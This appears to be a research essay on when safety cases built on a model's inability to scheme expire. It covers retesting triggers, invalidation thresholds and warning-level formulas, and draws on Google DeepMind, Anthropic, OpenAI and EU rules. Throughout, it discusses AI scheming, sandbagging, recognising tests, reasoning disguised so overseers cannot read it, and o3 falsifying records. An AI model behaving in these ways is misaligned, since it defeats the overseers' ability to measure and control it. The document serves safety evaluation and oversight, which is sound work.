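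The problem is worse for goal-directedness scores. With 30 attempts per setting, the difference between two scores could have a standard error of about 0.18. The rise from 0.60 to 0.70 would be well within that error, so the developer could not be sure the score had risen, let alone how fast. A thousand attempts per setting would cut the standard error to about 0.03.

### Training runs and unreleased models

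Models change when someone trains them, although months are a convenient unit for managers. A doubling time of 3.6 months is an average over many models. A developer that follows this trend and replaces its model every three months sees no growth for three months, then a jump to about 1.8 times the previous level on the day of the replacement.

A single training run can also improve a model much faster than the trend. In Pu and colleagues' run on everyday apps, the odds of success doubled 3.7 times, and the run could have finished in little more than a day on a hundred chips. The model was small and the tests used the same simulated apps as the training, so we shouldn't expect time horizons to grow this fast. But if a developer had tested that model just before the run, a two-month validity period would not have protected against the change.

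It would be safer to limit the amount of training as well as the time, and to stop relying on the result when either limit is reached. The training limit needs its own growth rate, which isn't constant. Yang and colleagues' terminal run averaged about 65,000 attempts per doubling of the odds, but closer to 13,000 in its first ten steps. Both figures are rough because the test was noisy. A limit based on the average would have been about five times too high at the start, when a developer has just finished testing and is most confident in the result.

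Another delay arises because outsiders mostly see models only when companies release them, and the companies may have been using them for some time by then. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google said in September 2026 that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. If a company's internal models are two months ahead of its released ones, an expiry date calculated from released models is two months too late for internal use. In the example, that would leave about three days.

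This matters most for internal use, since a model inside an AI company may work on its own monitoring or on its successor's training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a model's first *external* deployment. Google also reviews high-risk internal uses in advance, but only for models that have reached one of the relevant capability levels. Lighter checks on checkpoints after training only partly close this gap.

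### Google DeepMind's four-month limit

Google DeepMind put a time limit on its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that severe harm would require both stealth at the level of top humans and basic situational awareness, and that the model did not have both. It expected the same to be true of "immediate successors" within four months.

Google's reasoning about successor models used alert thresholds, warning levels set below the ability level it considers critical. If a model stayed below the alert threshold, Google assumed that any model it developed before the next regular tests would stay below the critical level. This works if the gap between the two levels is larger than the growth between tests. If stealth had grown as fast as time horizons do now, it would have more than doubled in four months, so the alert threshold would have had to be less than half the critical level.

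Barrett and colleagues reviewed the safety case from outside. Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which reviewers break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence and look for *defeaters*, doubts that would undo a claim.

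They found the four-month limit informal because Google DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. They wanted safety cases to state the conditions for reassessment. They also explained why the company would spend those months adding the abilities it had claimed were absent. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful on its own. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception requires understanding what other people believe, which helps in almost any conversation.

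The review illustrates the difficulty, since it came out in April 2026, eleven months after the safety case. Even if the reviewers had started on the day of publication, the review would have taken three of the four months. In the invented example, a three-month review after the tests would end almost a month after the argument stopped being valid.

The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million. Neither event required anyone to hide anything. They are good evidence that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, which also counts against relying on a model's lack of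 persistence. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both were accidents, and a model that wanted such an outcome would still have to find the right change and get people to accept it. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the $1 billion financial threshold the reviewers chose for severe harm after finding that Google DeepMind's safety case had not defined the term.

The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. This was partly because the tests might not reflect the tools, memory and accumulated context the model would have at work, and partly because Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers declined to put numbers on these judgements because the numbers would have been highly subjective.

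Some of the reviewers' criticisms depend on what the safety case was for. They could not tell whether Google had used it to decide on a release or had meant it as research, or whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They applied the standards for a release decision anyway, and deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe. That is a good way to find flaws in an argument, but if the document was a research exercise, some of the missing engineering records are no surprise. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field and praised Google DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

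The review did not test the model, so it contains no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. It also did not show that four months was too long, because nobody had measured how fast stealth was improving. Results from the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, provide a rough check. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published six months after the safety case, the model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. It did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in many cases it scored lower.

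At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons would have roughly tripled in those six months. An expiry date calculated from time horizons would have been too pessimistic about these tests, and a developer should not assume that a growth rate for one ability applies to another. But four stealth challenges are far too few to establish a rate. If the model had solved one more, its odds of success would have risen from 1:3 to 1:1, which is 1.6 doublings. Google had also run the tests on a similar earlier version of the model, which it expected to perform about as well as the final one.

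Google described these tests as exploratory and attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, but the inability claim affected its conclusions. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

Outside testing also showed that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage that took many steps. This reassurance is close to an argument from low goal-directedness because it depends on the model failing to finish long tasks. Training on long tasks would probably weaken it in the same way.

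### Removing the inability claim

In August 2026, two of the reviewers and four new colleagues tried to use Google DeepMind's argument in a safety case of their own (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people. The company wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

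Google DeepMind's argument was a poor fit for RobotCorp because it assumed the oversight that exists inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model. On this reading, the argument was really a control argument, although Google DeepMind had presented it as an inability argument. RobotCorp also had to exclude losses above $10 million, while the reviewers had used a figure of $1 billion for severe harm.

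The RobotCorp safety case aims to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. It addresses sabotage through the robots' software with an inability argument, physical limits on the robots that no software can override, and checks on all code before it enters the product. The researchers expect to remove the inability argument from any future version. They kept it as extra support but described it elsewhere in the document as flawed, which made the whole case less coherent. They also expect inability arguments in general to stop being viable for the most capable models.

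This is a forecast, and RobotCorp is fictional, so it is not evidence of Google's plans. The replacement is not ready, because the researchers have yet to gather the evidence that the code checks work. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls. They acknowledge that a genuine inability argument, which would assume no oversight, would be very useful to companies that build on other people's models.

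RobotCorp's three-month claim improves on Google DeepMind's four-month limit. The evidence for the code checks applies only to a stated model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may still propose code but can't merge it into the product until the new combination has passed the tests. So when a training run produces a new version, the agent must stop merging code immediately, even if the three months aren't over.

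### What Google relies on now

Google continued to use the inability claim after Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, lists both levels of "instrumental reasoning" as not reached, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), which logs changes to companies' documents. "Instrumental reasoning" was Google's name for the combination of stealth and situational awareness.

In April, Google replaced these exploratory levels with a single "tracked" level in its framework. A model reaches this level when, without further safeguards, Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google still relies on an inability argument, accepting the risk because the model should lack the abilities needed for serious harm. Once a model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness, Google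 periodically assesses its tendencies, its abilities and the defences against it, including in high-risk internal use. Google may then accept the risk because the defences are good enough, or because the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

Google has a plan for when the inability argument fails, but its framework is vague about when to expect that. Google can test more often if progress is too fast for its safety buffer, but it does not specify a growth rate or the buffer's size. It also defines alert thresholds only for its higher, "critical" levels, so the level for stealth and situational awareness has no such formal early warning.

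Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists AI control, which covers monitoring and prevention, among the company's safety and security mitigations. These safeguards do not depend on the model being unable to scheme. The report also assesses the model under the framework. The safeguards do not show that Google has given up the inability argument, because a company can sensibly monitor a model that it also considers incapable of scheming.

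Evidence from monitoring can also expire, sometimes suddenly. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google warned that reading a model's reasoning could lose its safety benefits if the model began to reason less legibly. Suppose a developer accidentally penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model might learn to take the shortcuts without mentioning them, and monitoring its reasoning could lose much of its value in one training run. A formula based on doubling times could not predict this, because it could happen without the model becoming more capable.

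## When to test again and which results end the argument

An expiry date on the safety argument protects a developer against steady growth in goal-directedness, but not against an unusual training run, a new tool or a disturbing discovery in the logs. To handle these, the developer needs to write down two kinds of rule in advance. A retesting trigger is an event after which the developer must gather the evidence again. An invalidation threshold is a test result at which the developer may no longer use the argument.

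A retest trigger means that the old results may no longer describe the model in use, not that the model is dangerous. A company that treats every trigger as bad news has a reason to choose triggers that rarely go off. It is also a mistake to find testing on schedule reassuring in itself, because a company can do that for years without deciding which score would change its mind about the safety argument.

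The developer also has to decide what happens between the trigger and the new result. In the RobotCorp example, the agent stops merging code until the new version has passed its tests. Without a rule like this, a developer whose tests take a month will rely for that month on evidence it has marked as out of date.

### Events that should lead to a new test

Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to check. It helps with changes that don't appear in the company's own records, such as when outsiders publish a scaffold that gets more out of an unchanged model. But capabilities can change a lot between scheduled tests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, and a single training run may add much more.

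Total training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is also easy to log. It was a sensible trigger for retesting when companies improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training. It works badly for reinforcement learning, which can change a model's behaviour a great deal with little compute. Suppose that reinforcement learning accounts for 5 per cent of a model's training compute and that the developer retests whenever the total quadruples. If the developer expands only the reinforcement learning, its compute can grow 61-fold before a retest is due.

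A short run can be even easier to miss. Pu and colleagues' training run on everyday apps more than tripled the success rate in about 2,690 GPU-hours. If the model's earlier training had taken a million GPU-hours (an invented figure), the run would have added less than 0.3 per cent to the total.

Some developers have used *effective compute* instead, which also counts improvements in training methods. For example, using three times the computing power with methods three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute. This measure could in principle account for a short but powerful run, if the developer counted the run's effect rather than the computing power it used. But the developer would have to test the model to know that effect, and the trigger was supposed to be a way to decide whether a test was necessary.

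Counting reinforcement learning separately is better, but the same number of attempts can have very different effects. At the average rates in Pu and colleagues' two runs, 50,000 attempts would add about 11 percentage points on everyday apps and 3 on software repair. Much of the change can come in the first few steps. A count of attempts would also miss persistence learned by imitating long examples, and would raise false alarms when a developer trained heavily on short maths problems. Developers could reduce these problems by testing after every agentic run that produces a checkpoint anyone will use, and keeping the count as a limit within long runs.

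Longer training episodes bear more directly on persistence. Long tasks reward recovery from errors, and they extend the period over which a goal within the episode can motivate deception. The developer chooses the tasks, so a planned increase in their length can trigger a new test before training starts. However, a model may fail at long tasks for months and then, after becoming slightly more reliable at each step, begin to succeed and learn from them without any increase in task length. The developer should therefore record the length of both the tasks it sets and the attempts that succeed.

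New tools and memory can be a reason to test again, even without any training. This is especially true of long-term memory, which may let a model carry a goal from one session to the next. That would remove one of the better reasons for doubting that it could keep a secret goal. Reviewers can use this trigger only if the safety case lists the tools and memory that the model had when it was tested. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain a description of the scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. Even a complete list would not cover tools that customers add later or that an agent builds for itself.

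A jump in time horizon is useful as a trigger for retesting because it would show up whether it came from better training data, a longer run or a cleverer scaffold. But the developer has to run a test to see the jump, and the estimates are noisy. A time horizon also measures success at ordinary tasks, so it could rise quickly while stealth did not improve, as may have happened with Gemini 3 Pro. Such a false alarm would do little harm if the only consequence is another test.

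An incident during deployment can reveal a problem that every test missed, but it comes late, possibly after the harm. A successful scheme would not produce a visible incident, so a long period without incidents is weak evidence that the model cannot scheme. Near misses and suspicious log entries are more useful because they are more common and do less harm.

No single trigger for retesting is enough, so a reasonable minimum would be a quick test after every agentic training run and every change of tools or memory, and a full test whenever the quick test shows a marked change or a fixed period has passed. An incident should lead straight to a full test.

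### What companies and the EU require

Companies already have rules for repeating their safety tests, but they did not write them for arguments based on low goal-directedness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* are the companies' own policies on the most severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules that companies can follow to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

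| Rules | Regular interval | Events that call for a new test or report | Nearest term to goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks (analysis within 30 days) | "Goal-directed operation" |
| Google, April 2026 | None for tests | First external release; the end of a post-training run (lighter check) | "Agency", "instrumental reasoning" |
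| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None | New frontier model for release; much more capable agent, even for internal use; significant change in deployment | "Long-range autonomy" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Decision every 6 months on whether to update the report | Further post-training that changes capabilities; riskier use; serious incident | Autonomous operation for "sustained periods" |
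| EU Code by Samwald and colleagues | At least every 6 months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Material change through post-training, tools or more computation in use; changed use; serious incident or near miss | "Propensities" |

None of these testing rules mentions reinforcement learning by name, although three refer to post-training, which includes it. Only Anthropic's policy uses the term "goal-directed". It recommends a strong argument against sabotage once AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for goal-directed operation and subterfuge. That condition determines when a developer needs an argument, not when it has to test again.

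None of the rules now requires retesting after a set increase in compute either, though Anthropic's once did. Its October 2024 version called for comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic had raised the time limit from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

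That was a reasonable trade, but time horizons now grow more between tests. At METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, they would grow 1.8-fold in six months. At the recent rate, they grow that much in three. A developer that wants to allow the same growth between tests as before would have to return to the three-month interval that Anthropic found too short.

Anthropic's current risk reports may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The evidence could therefore be seven months old just before the next report, long enough for a 3.8-fold increase in horizon. The extra analyses of riskier models should keep the evidence more current. But for internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, rather than when training ends.

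Google checks its models after each post-training run, which suits this problem better than testing on a fixed schedule. The check uses general information such as the model's size and its scores on standard benchmarks, and Google may add quick versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. Google does a full assessment only if the gains could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. A run that made a model more persistent but barely improved its benchmark scores might not trigger one.

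The EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) comes closest to what an argument from low goal-directedness needs. It requires companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and to update the report if one of those conditions comes true. A company that relied on low goal-directedness would have to write these conditions itself. It would also have to describe, in general terms, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in their propensities. If it deliberately changes a model that is already on the market, it has to finish any necessary reassessment before releasing the change.

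The Code leaves some gaps. A company can skip the six-monthly update if it will release a more capable model within a month. It doesn't have to write a report until it is about to put a model on the market. Companies are supposed to keep running lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points that may depend on time, training compute or new tools, but each company sets its own thresholds.

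Balesni and colleagues suggest testing whenever general capability has risen by a set amount, rather than on regular dates. For instance, a developer could run the full tests each time a quick estimate of the time horizon had risen by 25 per cent. At the recent rate this would happen about every five weeks, and more often if progress sped up. The method works only if the quick estimate is reliable and the model does not deliberately keep it low.

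### Setting a warning level

Even with frequent tests, a developer needs to know how close to the threshold a model can come before the next results might arrive too late. Suppose that the developer tests every three months and each round takes one month. The next results will then arrive four months after it saved the checkpoint it has just tested. The model in use could improve throughout that time, so the developer needs a lower level at which to act:

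warning level = T / 2^((i + t)/D)

T is the invalidation threshold, i is the interval between tests, t is the time a test takes, and D is the doubling time; i, t and D are in months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, in four months, so the warning level for a threshold of 16 hours is about 7.4 hours.

| Change to the example | Growth between checkpoint and next results | Warning level (hours) |
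|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2-fold | 7.4 |
| Horizons double every 3 months | 2.5-fold | 6.3 |
| Horizons double every 5 months | 1.7-fold | 9.2 |
| Tests every 6 months | 3.8-fold | 4.2 |
| Tests every month, taking a week | 1.3-fold | 12.6 |

If a model scores below 7.4 hours, the developer can wait for the next scheduled round of testing. Between 7.4 and 16 hours, the argument still holds for the tested model but may fail before the next results, so the developer should run the next test early and start preparing safeguards that do not depend on the argument. At 16 hours or more, the developer can no longer rely on the argument.

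These levels are optimistic because they assume exact measurement and complete elicitation. Allowing for an error as large as the one in METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview lowers the warning level from 7.4 to 3.4 hours, if we accept a 5 per cent chance of being too late. Allowing one doubling for better elicitation halves that to 1.7 hours. The formula also assumes average growth. On METR's central estimates, the time horizon grew 2.25-fold between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which alone would have slightly exceeded the margin.

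The required threshold is hard to defend for the most capable models. If a model already has a horizon of 40 hours, its developer would need a threshold above 86 hours for the test result to stay valid until the next test. The developer would have to argue that an agent able to finish two weeks of human work still could not scheme.

A warning level for the GD score is harder to set because nobody has measured how fast the score rises. In the earlier invented example, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.70 in three months and the threshold was 0.90. Over four months, the log-odds method gives a warning level of 0.83 and a straight line gives 0.77. Until someone knows which is more accurate, the developer should use 0.77.

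### Results that could end the argument

Leading models some time ago passed one obvious threshold for ending the argument, which is any success at scheming reasoning under strong elicitation, including fine-tuning. A single success refutes the claim that the model cannot do it, whatever its average score. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues already thought leading models were close to scheming reasoning, though only of a kind that overseers could easily notice, and Meinke's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* reported success. A developer that adopted this threshold for a leading model today would probably find that the argument already failed.

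Any success at *obfuscated* scheming reasoning is a narrower and more useful threshold. The best remaining version of the argument relies on overseers being able to read the model's plans, so it fails as soon as the model can disguise them.

If a model fails in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A hundred failures with no successes are thus compatible with a success rate of 3 per cent. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 failures with no successes. Even at that rate, an agent that had a reason to scheme in 10,000 assignments would succeed about ten times.

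A GD score near 1 would end the simplest form of the argument, since the model would be using nearly all the ability it has. It is a poor threshold for the narrower form, in which a high score supports the safety case because it means the model was really trying when it failed. With 30 attempts per setting, the standard error could be about 0.13, so to be 95 per cent confident that the true score was below 0.90, a developer would need a measured score below about 0.69. With a thousand attempts, a measured score below about 0.86 would be enough. The developer would also need harder tasks than the block towers, on which the best models had little room left to improve.

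Another possible threshold is goal pursuit that outlasts the interval between human reviews. This fits scheming better than a fixed number of hours does, because a schemer has to behave well while someone is looking and then resume its plan. But the threshold should not be defined by time alone. If the developer moved from weekly to daily reviews, a goal would have to last only a day, rather than a week, to end the argument, even though the deployment had become safer.

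Counting reviews would be better. The tester could give a model a covert side goal, interrupt the work with a realistic review and see whether the model returns to the goal afterwards. If it returns even occasionally after fine-tuning, the developer can no longer claim that reviews will stop a long plan. The test does not cover plans that fit between two reviews. Agents often work several times faster than people, and one that worked five times as fast could do a person's working week in the eight hours between a morning and an evening review.

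The argument should also end when the test can no longer distinguish between models. If an old model and a much more capable new one both get nearly full marks, the test can't show whether the new one is twice or ten times as persistent. This has already happened with the original test of goal drift and, above 16 hours, with METR's older tasks. If every model fails everything, the test may be too hard to detect an improvement that matters.

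A bad test can end an inability argument because the developer has to support the claim. OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to other risks. In *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes such a decision in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company had some evidence, since the tests had shown significant advances, but it did not wait for proof.

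The loss of a usable test is the easiest of these thresholds to apply and should always be included. The thresholds most directly related to the danger are success at obfuscated scheming reasoning and a covert goal that survives a review.

### False alarms, cost and models that recognise tests

Checking more thresholds increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer checks three thresholds in each of four rounds a year, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 46 per cent. Requiring a second positive result on fresh tasks would reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. But if each test misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time, requiring two positive results raises the chance of a miss to 36 per cent.

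A sensible compromise is to suspend the argument after the first positive result and use the second test to decide whether to reinstate it. A false alarm would then mean a few weeks of extra monitoring or restricted use. That may be expensive for a company about to release a product, which is a good reason to set the thresholds before anyone knows the scores. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU Code's fixed risk tiers prevent companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. Google, by contrast, may raise an alert threshold that a model has already reached if the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Such a change can be legitimate, but the developer should have to justify it with evidence it lacked when it set the threshold.

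The tests take more human work as models improve. To measure a horizon of 40 hours, a developer needs tasks that take people longer than that. If four professionals each attempted twenty 80-hour tasks, they would spend 6,400 hours in total, or more than three years of one person's working time. The developer can reuse the tasks, but each reuse increases the risk that they will end up in training data.

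Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and o3 did so increasingly often during its reinforcement learning. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could stay below every threshold, and testing it more often would not fix this. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on misaligned systems, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

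The developer can treat a rise in how often the model recognizes tests as sufficient reason to test again, and can compare test results with logs of ordinary work. If the developer finds signs of sandbagging, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* proposes either using elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper limit on what the model could have scored. In an inability argument, that limit may well be above the threshold, and suspected sandbagging is then enough to end the argument.

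### Whether a later low score can restore the argument

If a model crosses a threshold and then scores lower on a retest, the lower score should not count for much unless the model has changed, because the earlier result already showed what the model can do. Developers will be tempted to retest in the hope of a lower score. They should keep the highest valid result and set it aside only if they find a specific fault, such as a scoring program that counted failures as successes.

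The same point can be put in numbers. Suppose that, after the first result, the developer thinks it 90 per cent likely that the model has the ability. A model without the ability would score low 95 per cent of the time. A model with it would score low 30 per cent of the time, through bad luck, poor elicitation or sandbagging. After one low score, the probability that the model has the ability is

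(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.74

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how little one reassuring result can establish. Repeating the same test would add less evidence than the formula implies, because a model that recognised the test once would probably recognise it again.

Further training makes it harder to tell what a model can do. If a developer trains a model to stop pursuing covert goals and it stops, it may have lost the ability or may only have stopped showing it. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty when safety training almost stopped o3 from falsifying records. The developer can investigate by fine-tuning the new version on a few examples of the lost behaviour. If the behaviour returns almost at once, the ability was still there. If the model needs about as much training as one that never had the ability, that is some evidence that the ability is gone.

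A safer course is to go back to a checkpoint from before the change. The developer can rely on that checkpoint's results if they are still valid and nobody has since found a better way to elicit its abilities. Removing a tool may also restore the argument if the model passed without the tool and cannot obtain or build a replacement. In both cases the argument applies to a different system, and the developer still has no argument for the one that failed.

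### Arguments that remain

After giving up the claim that a model cannot scheme, a developer can try to show that a scheming model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. Balesni and colleagues call this harm inability. The same training may weaken this argument too, because it also depends on what the model cannot do. A harm control argument is more durable because the developer assumes that the model can scheme and will try to defeat the safeguards. To support it, the developer must have red-teamers, often with a model's help, do their best to defeat the safeguards first.

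Evidence of alignment can support either argument, but it is still too immature to be the only basis for a safety case. A developer might use tests that give the model an apparent chance to misbehave, or argue that the model's training lacks the features that have led to scheming in other models. In its policy, Anthropic says it expects a similar progression. A safety case against sabotage may at first rely heavily on what models cannot do, and later combine tests of ability with code review, monitoring, restricted access and evidence that models are not inclined to deceive.

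Controls take time to build and red-team, so a developer needs to start on them before the argument fails. In the example with a 16-hour threshold, a developer whose model scores exactly 7.4 hours has about three months from the day the results arrive to get controls ready.
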